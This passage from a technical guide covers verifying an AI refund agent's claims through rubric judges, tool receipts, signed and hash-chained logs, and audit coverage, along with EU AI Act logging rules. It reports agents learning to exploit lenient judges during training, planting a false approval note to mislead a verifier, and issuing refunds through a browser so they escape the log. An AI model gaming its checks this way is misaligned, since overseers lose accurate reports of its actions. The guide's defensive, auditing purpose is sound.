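*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, reports that one weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% of scientific criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, using a panel of leading models as the reference. This kind of imbalance is dangerous in training because the agent can learn to provoke wrong acceptances and gains from each one. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak medical judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

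Better judges solve only part of the problem. Even with the strong judge, other judges working without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute such results to what the rubric leaves out. An agent can satisfy every listed criterion while its work gets worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. If the refund rubric has no criterion about second refunds, even a perfectly accurate judge won't penalise them.

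Some researchers plant known weaknesses in a judge to see how models learn to exploit them during training, as in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Checking the Checkers* reports that models in one such experiment began to exploit six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. An auditing agent with no information about the judge identified all six affected runs.

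*Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for those signs by having a second, stronger judge grade the same answers every 20 training steps. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects, along with the gap between their overall scores. A training judge that is always slightly too generous produces a constant gap, so a gap that widens during training suggests that the model is learning to produce whatever that judge accepts.

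The stronger judge can be wrong as well. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used as the reference. For refunds, the shop can compare the training judge's verdicts with the payment service's records, which are a better reference.

Most of this research concerns written answers, and an agent that changes a database may exploit its judge in other ways. Requiring retrievable evidence should make persuasive wording less effective, but nobody has shown how well SAURON would withstand this kind of training. The study planted faults that imitate reward hacking, but none of its agents had been trained against SAURON. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* acknowledges that text written by an agent could still mislead the parts of SAURON that rely on a model. For example, an agent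 might learn to write in the order record that the payments team had approved the refund. The locator would lead to this note and the claim checker would find that it supported the claim, so the verifier would also have to know who wrote it.

A shop can create a milder version of the same pressure without training a model. If it tries 50 prompts and keeps the one whose results the judge scores highest, it may select the prompt that produces the most convincing messages. It should compare the shortlisted prompts on refunds confirmed by the payment service, and use the judge's scores only for qualities that the refund record can't show.

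## Recording where the evidence is and who vouches for it

Months after the shop reaches its verdict on order 4471, somebody may question it. By then, the refund record, the policy page and the trace may have moved or changed. The shop therefore has to store with each verdict a reference that leads to the evidence and shows whether it has changed. The reference must also show who made the record, because a record can be easy to find and still be false.

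### The fields of an evidence reference

Agent QC's specification for quality reports lists fields for such a reference. It requires an identifier, the kind of evidence, its source and its scope, and it recommends a time and an environment. Evidence that involves credentials or user data also needs a redaction status. The specification is a proposal, not an established standard, and it has no field for a hash of the evidence. With a hash added, a reference for the refund could have these eight fields:

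| Field | What it records | For order 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A name that other records can use | `ev-4471-03` |
| Kind | The type of evidence | A refund record read from the payment service |
| Locator | Where to find it | The refund's identifier at the payment service, and the path of the saved copy |
| Claim covered | The statement it should support | "The payment service has refunded $245 on order 4471" |
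| Time | When the checker read it | 18 September 2026, 10:01:20 UTC |
| Environment | The system it came from | Live payments, API version and account |
| Content hash | The hash of the saved copy, for detecting changes | `sha256:5d1e…` |
| Redaction status | What the shop removed, and from which copy | Customer's name removed from the copy for reviewers |

The environment field is easy to overlook. Payment companies give developers a test system where a refund can look real although no money moves. If a reference omits the environment, an auditor could find a valid record of a test refund and mistake it for a real one.

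One record can also support several claims. The payment service's reply, for example, might show both that a refund exists and that no earlier one does. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) requires separate evidence for each outcome, even when the same log supports several. This keeps a reviewer from assuming that a record checked for one claim was checked for all of them.

A timestamp is only as reliable as the clock that supplied it. Msebenzi's *The evidence.\* Family* (2026) proposes a format for records of agents' actions and forbids verifiers to treat a record's own timestamp as proof of when the action took place. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts may change at any time and expire within six months, so this format is also a proposal.

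If the shop removes the customer's name from a refund record, the redacted copy no longer matches the original's hash, so each copy needs its own hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, avoid redaction by encrypting the details of each action with a different key and keeping only hashes and basic information in the open log. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys and can read the details of only those three. This restriction works only while the operator controls disclosure, because the keys for a batch all derive from one batch key, and anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch.

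### When a locator is not enough

A locator leads to whatever is at an address now. The shop's policy page shows the 14-day return period, although the 30-day version applied to order 4471. If an employee corrects the purchase date, the database row's contents change but its address doesn't. An auditor who follows either locator will find a real record that doesn't explain the agent's decision.

Adding a version number solves the problem if the publisher keeps old versions and never edits them. The shop can arrange that for its own policy, but it has less control over a supplier's website. For outside sources, it should save a snapshot, which is a copy of what the agent or checker received.

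Somebody could also have edited a snapshot since it was saved. To check, the auditor calculates the content hash of the saved copy and compares it with the one in the reference. Nobody can recover the original contents from the hash, so if the shop loses the copy, the hash is only a record that something existed.

The shop should hash the saved copy, not the live record. A refund's status normally changes from "pending" to "succeeded", and a hash of the live record would then stop matching even though nobody had tampered with it.

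Two programs can also calculate different hashes for the same facts. `{"amount":24500,"currency":"usd"}` and `{"currency":"usd","amount":24500}` describe the same refund, but they are different strings. Msebenzi therefore requires a fixed way of writing every record before hashing it. The draft also rejects a record that contains the same field twice. Many programs would silently keep the last value, so the program that checks a record with two amounts could use a different amount from the program that signed it.

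### Tying the evidence to one claim and one run

Suppose the shop stores a policy passage and a trace as evidence that order 4471 is eligible. The passage comes from the correct policy, the trace is complete, and both match their hashes. But the trace might come from the agent's work on order 4417, or the passage might have supported a different statement. Checking each record separately would not reveal either error.

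Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by calculating one hash over everything that belongs together. Their receipt identifies:

- the claim, by the event, field and character positions where it appears in the agent's output
- the supporting passage, by its document, start and end positions, exact quotation and hash
- the run, by a hash of its events in order, up to and including the answer
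- the version of the source, and whether the agent had permission to read it

The receipt then combines them:

joint digest = SHA-256(label ‖ run hash ‖ claim hash ‖ claim position ‖ evidence hash ‖ manifest hash)

Here ‖ joins values end to end, the label names the format, and the manifest identifies the run's settings and document versions. A verifier rebuilds each part from the stored files. If someone moves the claim to another run, at least one part changes, so the joint digest no longer matches.

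Hu and colleagues tested this with 1,280 substitutions, such as swapping in evidence from another claim or an older document. The joint receipt exposed 1,275 of them and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid cases. It exposed 99% of the transplanted claims, compared with 18% for a citation stored beside a separate trace. Giving the citation and trace the same run number, as many logging systems do with everything they store, raised the 18% to only 23%.

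The check is much faster than rerunning the agent. Writing the receipt took 0.19 milliseconds, verifying it took 0.47 milliseconds, and rechecking the stored files took 1.31 milliseconds. Rerunning the agent to see whether it produced the same trace took almost 17 seconds.

A digest can match even when the passage doesn't support the claim. In another test, Hu and colleagues altered 16 receipts so that the passage still shared many words with the claim but didn't support it, and a simple word-overlap test accepted all 16. On 384 pairs of claims and passages, a stricter rule that also compared numbers, names and dates and checked for contradictions accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32% for word overlap. The joint digest only ensures that the right claim and passage are examined together, so the shop still needs a way to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

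Like Liu's completion gate, the method also assumes that the software recording the run can be trusted.

### A tool receipt for the refund

The agent should not write the record itself. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, gives this job to the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. When the agent requests a tool call, the runtime makes it, hashes the input and output, and signs a receipt with a secret key. The agent receives the output and the receipt's identifier but never the key.

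When the checker in R06 reads the refund record, the runtime could produce this receipt:

```yaml
id: rcpt-7c41
tool_name: read_refunds
input_hash: SHA-256 of {"order":"4471"}
output_hash: SHA-256 of the payment service's full reply
result_count: 1
facts: {amount: 24500, currency: usd, status: succeeded}
timestamp_ms: 1789725680000
duration_ms: 150
signature: HMAC of the identifier, tool name, both hashes and the time, made with the secret key
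```

HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key. Without the key, nobody can calculate a valid signature for a receipt they have invented or changed. The next table shows what the receipt would expose if the shop also kept the payment service's reply:

| What goes wrong | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| The agent cites a look-up that never took place | No receipt has that identifier |
| Somebody changes the tool name, a hash or the time in the receipt | The signature doesn't match |
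| Somebody changes "pending" to "succeeded" in the saved reply | The reply doesn't match the output hash |
| The agent tells the customer $254 | The amount differs from the receipt's facts |
| Somebody changes the amount under `facts` | The signature still matches |
| Somebody deletes the receipt | The remaining signatures still match |
| The payment service wrongly reports "succeeded" | Everything matches |

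The fifth row shows a gap in the published design. The signature covers neither the result count nor the facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate it. The shop can fix this by signing the whole receipt. Otherwise, it has to extract the facts again from the saved reply each time it checks them.

Another drawback of HMAC is that the same key creates and verifies signatures, so an outside auditor who could verify the shop's receipts could also forge them. In Msebenzi's draft, the operator instead signs with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which can only verify signatures.

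### How well tool receipts catch false statements

In Basu's system, the model labels each factual statement with where it came from, such as a tool's output, an inference or an outside source, and cites a receipt if it has one. Ordinary code then compares the statement with the receipt. Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated replies in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. A third were accurate, and the others contained one of six planted errors:

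| Planted error | Refund example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | The agent cites a look-up it never made | 94.2% |
| False report of finding nothing | "There are no earlier refunds", when the list contains one | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | $254 instead of $245 | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | Two refunds instead of one | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | "The money is on your card", inferred from "succeeded" | 82.3% |
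| Invented source | A policy page the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the accurate replies. The best of the other methods tested, a small classifier, detected 68% with 10% false alarms. The six types of error occurred equally often, so the overall rate should equal the average of their detection rates, but that average is 87%. The average across the four languages does match the reported 91%. Basu doesn't reconcile the two breakdowns, so the evidence supports no figure more precise than about nine in ten.

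The errors were also well suited to the method, because Basu created them by altering details that receipts record. A misleading paraphrase would be harder to catch. Detecting an inference presented as fact relies partly on the model labelling it as an inference, and 8% to 15% of replies, depending on the model, had no labels.

Checking a reply added about 12 milliseconds and no extra charge. The zero-knowledge proofs in the paper's title are a much slower alternative and can take minutes per query. They let someone confirm that a particular model produced a particular output without repeating the calculation. They wouldn't help the refund customer, because a model can run as designed and still write a false sentence.

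Comparing messages with receipts can also produce many false alarms. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) tested a small language model combined with matching rules on 60 replies from agents using real tool connections. This system caught 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims but flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Six of the false alarms involved tools whose names the software didn't recognise, and the other seven were accurate reports that an attempt had failed. Without access to the receipts, the system's accuracy fell from 77% to 58%. A shop using this software would first have to set it up to recognise the names of its own refund tools.

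### What a signature establishes

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed these exact contents, not that the contents are true. If the payment service mistakenly sends "succeeded", the runtime will record and sign the mistake. Maxwell notes that a faulty or dishonest server can thus lead to a false receipt with a valid signature.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends asking which property a mechanism supports, under what assumptions and against what threat, instead of asking whether evidence is "verifiable" in general. For order 4471, the hash supports the claim that the saved reply is unchanged. The signature supports the claim that the shop's runtime recorded the reply, provided nobody has stolen the key, but neither the hash nor the signature supports the claim that the money arrived.

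Verifiers should also distinguish a failed signature from a check they couldn't finish. Msebenzi's draft defines three verdicts: a record is valid if every check passes, invalid if the verifier found the right key and the signature failed against it, and unverifiable if the verifier couldn't finish, perhaps because the operator's key was unavailable. An auditor who treated every unverifiable record as a forgery would accuse the shop of fraud whenever its key server was down.

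### The operator, the receiving service and an outside log

How much a signature is worth depends on who holds the key and what they could gain from a false record. Three parties could vouch for the refund:

| Who vouches | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, as the agent's operator | The shop recorded this request and reply | The shop may have recorded something false, or replaced the record later |
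| The payment service | The service received this request and gave this answer | The service may be wrong, and calls that never reached it leave no record |
| An outside log | The record existed in this form when the log received its hash | The record may have been false from the start |

Basu's receipts and Msebenzi's records both come from the **operator**, the party that runs the agent. They are useful against the agent's mistakes because the agent has no signing key, but they are weaker in a dispute with the operator, which could sign a false record or keep two versions of the same history. Msebenzi states that these records are not neutral third-party testimony.

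The draft does make selective reporting harder. It requires a record of every action that a rule blocked, a person refused, an error stopped or a time limit ended, as well as those that succeeded. A log of successes alone couldn't show that the shop's refund limit had ever stopped a refund.

**The receiving service.** Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent calls should sign the receipt. Neither the agent nor its operator holds the service's key, so neither can forge its account. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the refund would proceed as follows:

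1. The agent sends the refund request with an access token. The token contains a public key belonging to the agent's owner, here the shop.
2. The payment service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and reply, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log.
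5. The owner later finds the receipt using a hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes. The tests used a stand-in for the public log, so the times leave out network delays.

If an agent never contacts the payment service, there is no receipt, and the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. The public log could also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and each of the ten would pass its checks. A service could collude with the operator. A genuine receipt can also be worded misleadingly, for example if a payment service records "success" when it accepts a refund request and the card scheme rejects the refund a week later.

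Services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero. Until services do take part, the closest substitute is for the shop's checker to read the refund record directly from the payment service and save the reply.

A receipt can also carry two signatures. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format in which the caller can sign the record too. If both the shop and the payment service had signed the refund receipt, neither could easily deny its contents later. The proposal is another Internet-Draft, which its author submitted independently.

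**An outside log.** The system of Bindschaedler and colleagues makes it hard to change a record after the fact, whoever wrote it. It starts with a hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the one before:

previous hash in entry i = H(entry i − 1)

Suppose the log records the order look-up, then the policy look-up, then the refund request. If somebody edits the policy entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the refund entry. No later entry stores the refund entry's hash, so a change to the refund entry would go unnoticed.

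The system therefore groups entries into batches, for example of 100. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, called the Merkle root. Each batch's root, M, is then combined with the value from the batch before:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The system publishes R on a blockchain, a public record that the operator can't rewrite. Nothing about the refund itself appears there. Anyone with the refund entry and a few neighbouring hashes can recalculate R and compare it with the published value.

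Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions in each of four ways:

| Alteration | Hash chain | With batches | With published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordered entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Two conflicting histories | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

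The last row matters most in a dispute because an operator could show one history to the customer and another to an auditor, each consistent on its own. Only a published value shows which history came first. Logs without hashes exposed none of the 40 alterations.

Recording an entry took about 48 millionths of a second and used 512 bytes. At the fees and exchange rate the researchers assumed, publishing the values for 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Larger batches cost less but leave entries unprotected for longer. With batches of 100 and one entry a second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to alter the newest entries before the batch closed.

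Most shops won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that can't be rewritten sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be cheaper for two companies that both trust it. Public anchoring makes sense when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper. For a card refund, the payment service already keeps a record that the shop can't edit.

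An operator shouldn't overstate what an anchored record proves, either. Msebenzi's draft forbids calling one "third-party attested", because the outside log received only a hash and no information about the action.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Hashes protect an entry only after somebody has written it, so it matters who can write to the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a 2026 review of agent security, found that most agents keep simple log files that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. The shop should therefore keep its log where the agent and its tools can't change it.

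*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this advice. Researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain correctly linked the entries it received, so there was no broken link to detect.

In 2026, few systems protected their records even against later edits. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks protection from weakest to strongest: none, append-only logs, logs with hash chains, and signed logs. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any safeguard that would reveal tampering.

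The remedy is to put both the log and the signing key outside every tool the agent can call, as *Agentic process evidence* does. Maxwell's software does this with a proxy, a separate program that passes messages between the agent and its tools. The proxy signs each exchange and removes the signing key from the settings it hands to the tools. It also records whether each call succeeded, failed, never started or ended in a crash. In 40 test calls, ten for each outcome, it recorded them all correctly and leaked no keys.

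A proxy can log only the requests that pass through it. If the refund agent could also open the payment company's website in a browser, it could issue a refund that left no entry in the shop's log. The shop should block that route or regularly compare its log with the payment company's list of refunds.

Recording can also fail. Msebenzi's draft requires the software to report such a failure, because someone reading the log later can't tell a missing entry from an action that never happened. It lets each operator decide whether work should continue. For refunds, the shop could let the agent keep looking things up but block new refund requests until the log is working again. If the log fails after the agent has sent a request, the checker should read the refund record and save a new entry.

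## Keeping enough evidence for a later audit

An auditor may be unable to tell from the shop's log whether the refund on order 4471 went through, even if nobody has altered the log. The log may lack a record that the claim depends on, or the shop may have kept the logs of its successful refunds and lost the others. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) treats these as separate problems of sufficiency and coverage. Evidence is sufficient if someone can work out from it whether the claim is true, and a set of records has coverage if it includes a record of every run that should have produced one.

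### Two refunds with the same log

Suppose the shop's log for order 4471 has three entries: the refund request, the payment service's reply and the agent's message to the customer. At least two histories could have produced it:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Logged request | 24500 on order 4471 | 24500 on order 4471 |
| Logged reply | "refund-received" | "refund-received" |
| Logged message | "Your refund of $245 has been processed." | "Your refund of $245 has been processed." |
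| What happened next | The customer received the money | The card scheme rejected the refund four days later |
| "The refund went through" | True | False |

An auditor who has only the log can't tell which history took place. Zhu and Chang define sufficiency so that it rules out such pairs. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two complete runs, E the set of fields that the operator keeps, φ_E(τ) the evidence that those fields preserve from run τ, and c(τ) whether the claim is true of that run. E is sufficient for c exactly when

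for all τ₁ and τ₂: φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

If two runs leave the same evidence, that evidence can settle a claim only if the claim is true in both runs or false in both. The three log entries can't settle whether the refund went through, but they may well be enough to show that the payment service received the request, which happened in both runs.

The shop can use the definition to review its contract. For each claim, someone looks for another history that would leave the same records but make the claim false. If one exists, the shop has to keep more evidence, such as the refund record that the checker reads under R06. That record would distinguish the two histories only if the checker read it after the rejection. A copy showing "succeeded" on 18 September is enough to show that the refund had that status that day, but a bank could still return the money in October.

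Sufficiency also depends on which histories the auditor considers possible. If the payment service might send false records, no record from it can establish whether the claim is true. The definition concerns the truth of the claim, not the verifier's answer, so an empty log doesn't become sufficient just because a verifier can avoid being wrong by always answering "inconclusive".

### What ordinary logs leave out

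Zhu and Chang applied the definition to a simulated hotel market in which one agent sells rooms to another. The buyer has private values that the seller can't see. Its gain from a purchase, called buyer surplus, is

surplus = value of the room to the buyer − price − value of the buyer's best alternative

If a room costs $245 and the buyer's best alternative would leave them $20 better off, a buyer who values the room at $300 gains $35 over that alternative, while one who values it at $270 gains $5. The conversation and the sale could be identical in both cases, so the transcript isn't enough to calculate the buyer's gain.

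The study considers 12 claims. Eight concern a single sale, such as whether it was completed and how much each side gained. The other four concern the experiment as a whole, such as whether the groups being compared differed only in the feature under test. The table gives the number of claims that each type of record determines:

| Record kept | Claims determined |
|---|---|
| Final scores | 0 of 12 |
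| Transcript and outcome | 0 of 12 |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 |
| Full record of each sale, including private values | 6 of 12 |
| ClaimReceipt's full record, including the experiment's plan | 12 of 12 |

The last row has a perfect score because Zhu and Chang chose the fields to fit these 12 claims. The zeros are more informative, although they reflect a strict standard. Even "the sale was completed" counts as undetermined unless a verifier can recompute the buyer's decision from its private values. A shop could reasonably accept less evidence for such a simple claim.

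Zhu and Chang tested whether their verifier follows its own rules by removing each of 13 groups of fields in turn. Every removal left at least one claim undetermined, so the verifier never fell back on a stored result after losing the evidence behind it. Likewise, if a saved refund record is missing, a shop's verifier should not accept an old report marked "verified" in its place.

They also ran the verifier on 1,392 records from earlier experiments. In 600 of these, the seller followed a fixed script, and the verifier reproduced everything from the seller's offer to the final scores. The other 792 came from experiments with language models. For these, the verifier started from the recorded offer and reproduced the steps that followed, because another call to the model might produce different text. The shop likewise needs to save the refund request and the message its agent produced, because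 it can't recover them by running the agent again.

Evidence can confirm a number without supporting the conclusion drawn from it. One of the earlier experiments compared selling agents with and without guardrails that restricted their behaviour. The verifier could recompute every sale, but it rejected the comparison because the two groups had made offers in different formats. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested a new prompt together with a new refund tool and attributed the improvement to the prompt. To prevent this, it has to keep the versions of the prompt, model, tools and grading program for both groups, along with the results.

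The verifier matched all five verdicts that people had reached in an earlier audit, and it returned the expected result for 11 planted faults and 8 harmless variations. These samples are small, and Zhu and Chang point out that a program giving a fixed answer to each type of question could also have matched the five human verdicts.

### Fixing the expected set in advance

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent 100 times before a release, and 90 runs succeed. If it keeps only those 90 records, an auditor will find that every record is complete and every refund correct, and will calculate a success rate of 100%. Examining the records individually can't reveal that the 10 failed runs are missing.

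Repeating failed runs can have a similar effect. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and the shop allows up to three independent attempts at each case but keeps only the last, the apparent success rate is 97.3%, which is the agent's pass@3.

Retrying is legitimate if the team declares it in advance and keeps a record of every attempt. One of the 11 planted faults was a retry that hid an earlier result, and the verifier marked the experiment's stability claim as invalid. The verifier accepted a matching case in which the record included the retry.

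An auditor can detect missing runs only by comparing the records with a list of planned runs made before anyone knew the results. ClaimReceipt includes this list in a signed manifest, which also fixes the retry rules, the analysis method and the thresholds. For the shop's release test, the manifest could list 20 scenarios with five numbered runs each, the contract version, and the success rate the agent must reach.

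Zhu and Chang tried this with 30 new runs, in which 15 buyers each met one seller with guardrails and one without. They signed the manifest and obtained an outside timestamp for it before issuing numbered tickets for the runs. All 30 runs produced a final record, 24 for accepted offers and 6 for rejected ones, and the verifier passed the set as complete.

They then withheld the last record. The other 29 still formed a valid hash chain because no later entry referred to the missing one, but the manifest listed 30 runs. The verifier returned "inconclusive" for both coverage and the accounts, and it no longer allowed even a descriptive report of the results. The missing run might have been a success, a failure or a crash. The check that both groups had used the same format still passed because it didn't depend on the missing record.

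For each sale, ClaimReceipt stored 9.9 KB and added less than half a millisecond, or 0.021% of the time the model took to run. At that size, records of 10,000 refunds a month would take up about 1.2 GB a year. Records with long conversations or screenshots would be much larger.

In daily use, the shop can't list its refunds in advance because it doesn't know who will ask for one. It could give each request a serial number before the agent starts work and require a final record for every number, even if the request is refused, abandoned or handed to staff. If numbers 801 to 900 have only 97 final records, the shop knows that three are missing and which requests to investigate.

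A refund made through the payment company's website would leave no gap in the numbers, so the shop still has to compare its records with the payment company's list. Zhu and Chang acknowledge the same limit and attach a note to every passing verdict that it covers only the runs that entered the system. The operator could also leave difficult cases out of the manifest, so an auditor has to ask how the shop chose its scenarios.

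The study is also limited because all its evidence comes from one simulated hotel market, and the 30 new runs used one small language model. A single operator held every key, including those for signing the manifest, signing the records and opening the private evidence. That operator could have run the experiment several times and presented the most favourable manifest and results. The outside timestamp shows when a manifest existed, but not whether there were others. Giving some of the keys to different organisations would separate the roles, but Zhu and Chang haven't tested this.

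The rules were also hard for an outsider to follow. When Zhu and Chang asked another language model to predict the verifier's verdict on 11 faults, it matched 3. They treat this result as exploratory because they had changed the procedure after the model ran out of space in its first attempt. The model struggled mainly because the rules left unclear whether a fault occurred before or after the operator had committed to the evidence. The shop could easily run a similar check by asking somebody outside the team to apply its contract to a few refunds. If that person reaches different verdicts, an auditor may too.

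### What to keep, encrypt or delete

The records needed to check a claim often contain private information. To recompute a buyer's surplus, an auditor needs the values that the seller in the hotel market can't see. For order 4471, an auditor may need the order record and the conversation, which could include the customer's name, address and date of birth.

ClaimReceipt divides each record in two. The public part contains identifiers, results and hashes, and the private part is encrypted so that only the holder of the auditor's key can open it. The shop could divide its own evidence in a similar way:

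| Evidence for order 4471 | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order and refund identifiers, amount, status, times, contract version and verdict | Keep in full, with access for the staff who handle refunds | They need these to find and understand the case |
| The 30-day refund policy | Keep in full, with an ordinary hash | The text was public, so the hash reveals nothing |
| The payment service's reply, the order record and the trace | Encrypt for the auditor | They can settle the claim but contain personal data |
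| The date of birth used to verify the customer | Keep a keyed hash, and encrypt its key | An auditor can check a date without the shop storing it |
| Passwords, access tokens and full card numbers | Never put them in the log | They add nothing to the proof, and a leak could be costly |

Replacing a private value with its hash instead of encrypting it is safe only if nobody can guess the value. A century has about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone who sees an ordinary hash of the customer's date of birth can hash all of them, probably in less than a second, and find the match. The tool receipt shown earlier has the same weakness, because its input hash comes from `{"order":"4471"}`. Somebody who knew the format could recover a four-digit order number in at most 10,000 attempts.

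To prevent this, Zhu and Chang use a keyed hash:

commitment = HMAC-SHA256ₙ(tag ‖ length of x ‖ x)

Here x is the private value, the tag labels it, and n is a nonce, a secret random value of 32 bytes that the software creates for each commitment. Someone who guesses the right date of birth can't confirm the guess without knowing n. Two customers with the same date of birth get different commitments, so nobody can link them by comparing hashes. The software stores n in the encrypted part of the record. Anyone who can decrypt that part can test guesses, so the shop has to control access to it as carefully as access to the date itself.

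Redaction can remove evidence that an audit needs. If the shop removes the payment method from every refund record before showing it to reviewers, a refund to the customer's card and a refund to a gift card would look the same in the redacted copies. Reviewers then couldn't check whether the money went back to the right place. The shop could have its software compare the payment methods before redaction and add "same card as the purchase: yes" to the copy, but reviewers would have to trust that software or ask the auditor to open the original.

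Deletion has a similar effect, and one of Zhu and Chang's tests shows how a system can handle it. They withheld the private part of all 30 records but kept the public part. As they had predicted in writing, the verifier still confirmed that all the runs were present and had used the same format, but it returned "inconclusive" for the eight claims about individual sales. If the shop deletes the private evidence for order 4471, it should likewise keep a short entry with the serial number, the deletion date and the rule that required it. An auditor could then tell a planned deletion from a lost record, but couldn't recheck the refund in either case.

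Zhu and Chang leave it to each operator to decide who may open the private part and when to delete it. To set a deletion date, the shop can start with how long somebody might question the claim. A bank may take 30 days to send back a failed refund, and a customer or auditor may raise a question a year later. Deleting the payment service's reply after a month would save little storage and leave those questions unanswered. But the shop has little reason to keep every conversation forever, since most of the text has no bearing on whether the refund went through.

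### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The law can also set a minimum period for keeping logs. The European Union's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk AI systems, which include those for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but the rules show what legislators expect of a log.

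According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping its provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after release
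- helping its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor its operation

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", but does not specify what most logs must contain. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people at a distance by their faces. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

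Two other articles set how long companies must keep the logs. Article 19, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. Providers must also keep their technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market, but this describes the system and its design, not what it did in a particular case.

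None of these duties applied yet in October 2026. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending law cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as part of the reason for the changes. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

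If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when its date arrives, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

Six months may also be too short for a company that later needs the evidence to defend its conduct. The amending law gives the AI Office, the European Commission's body for enforcing parts of the Act, up to five years from an infringement to impose fines on the companies it supervises directly. The Office can also order those companies to retain data and documents it considers necessary for an investigation, so they need a way to suspend automatic deletion.

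Keeping a log for longer doesn't make it prove more. The three-entry log for order 4471 will be consistent with both histories of the refund however long the shop keeps it. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a log to show that an action took effect. A regulator might argue that "appropriate" traceability for a system that pays out money includes the result of each payment, but the text doesn't settle this. Even the detailed rules for biometric systems require a record of who verified a match, but that record doesn't establish that the match was correct.

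*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and high-risk AI systems work together. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, not an official one. It attributes many serious failures to problems such as unclear roles and ineffective oversight, which such logs may not capture. For example, a refund of $600 needs approval under R09, and a log might show that a member of the payments team clicked "approve" at 10:04. An auditor would also need to know which records that person had in front of them, to judge whether they had a basis for the decision, and whether the agent then sent the refund they had approved.
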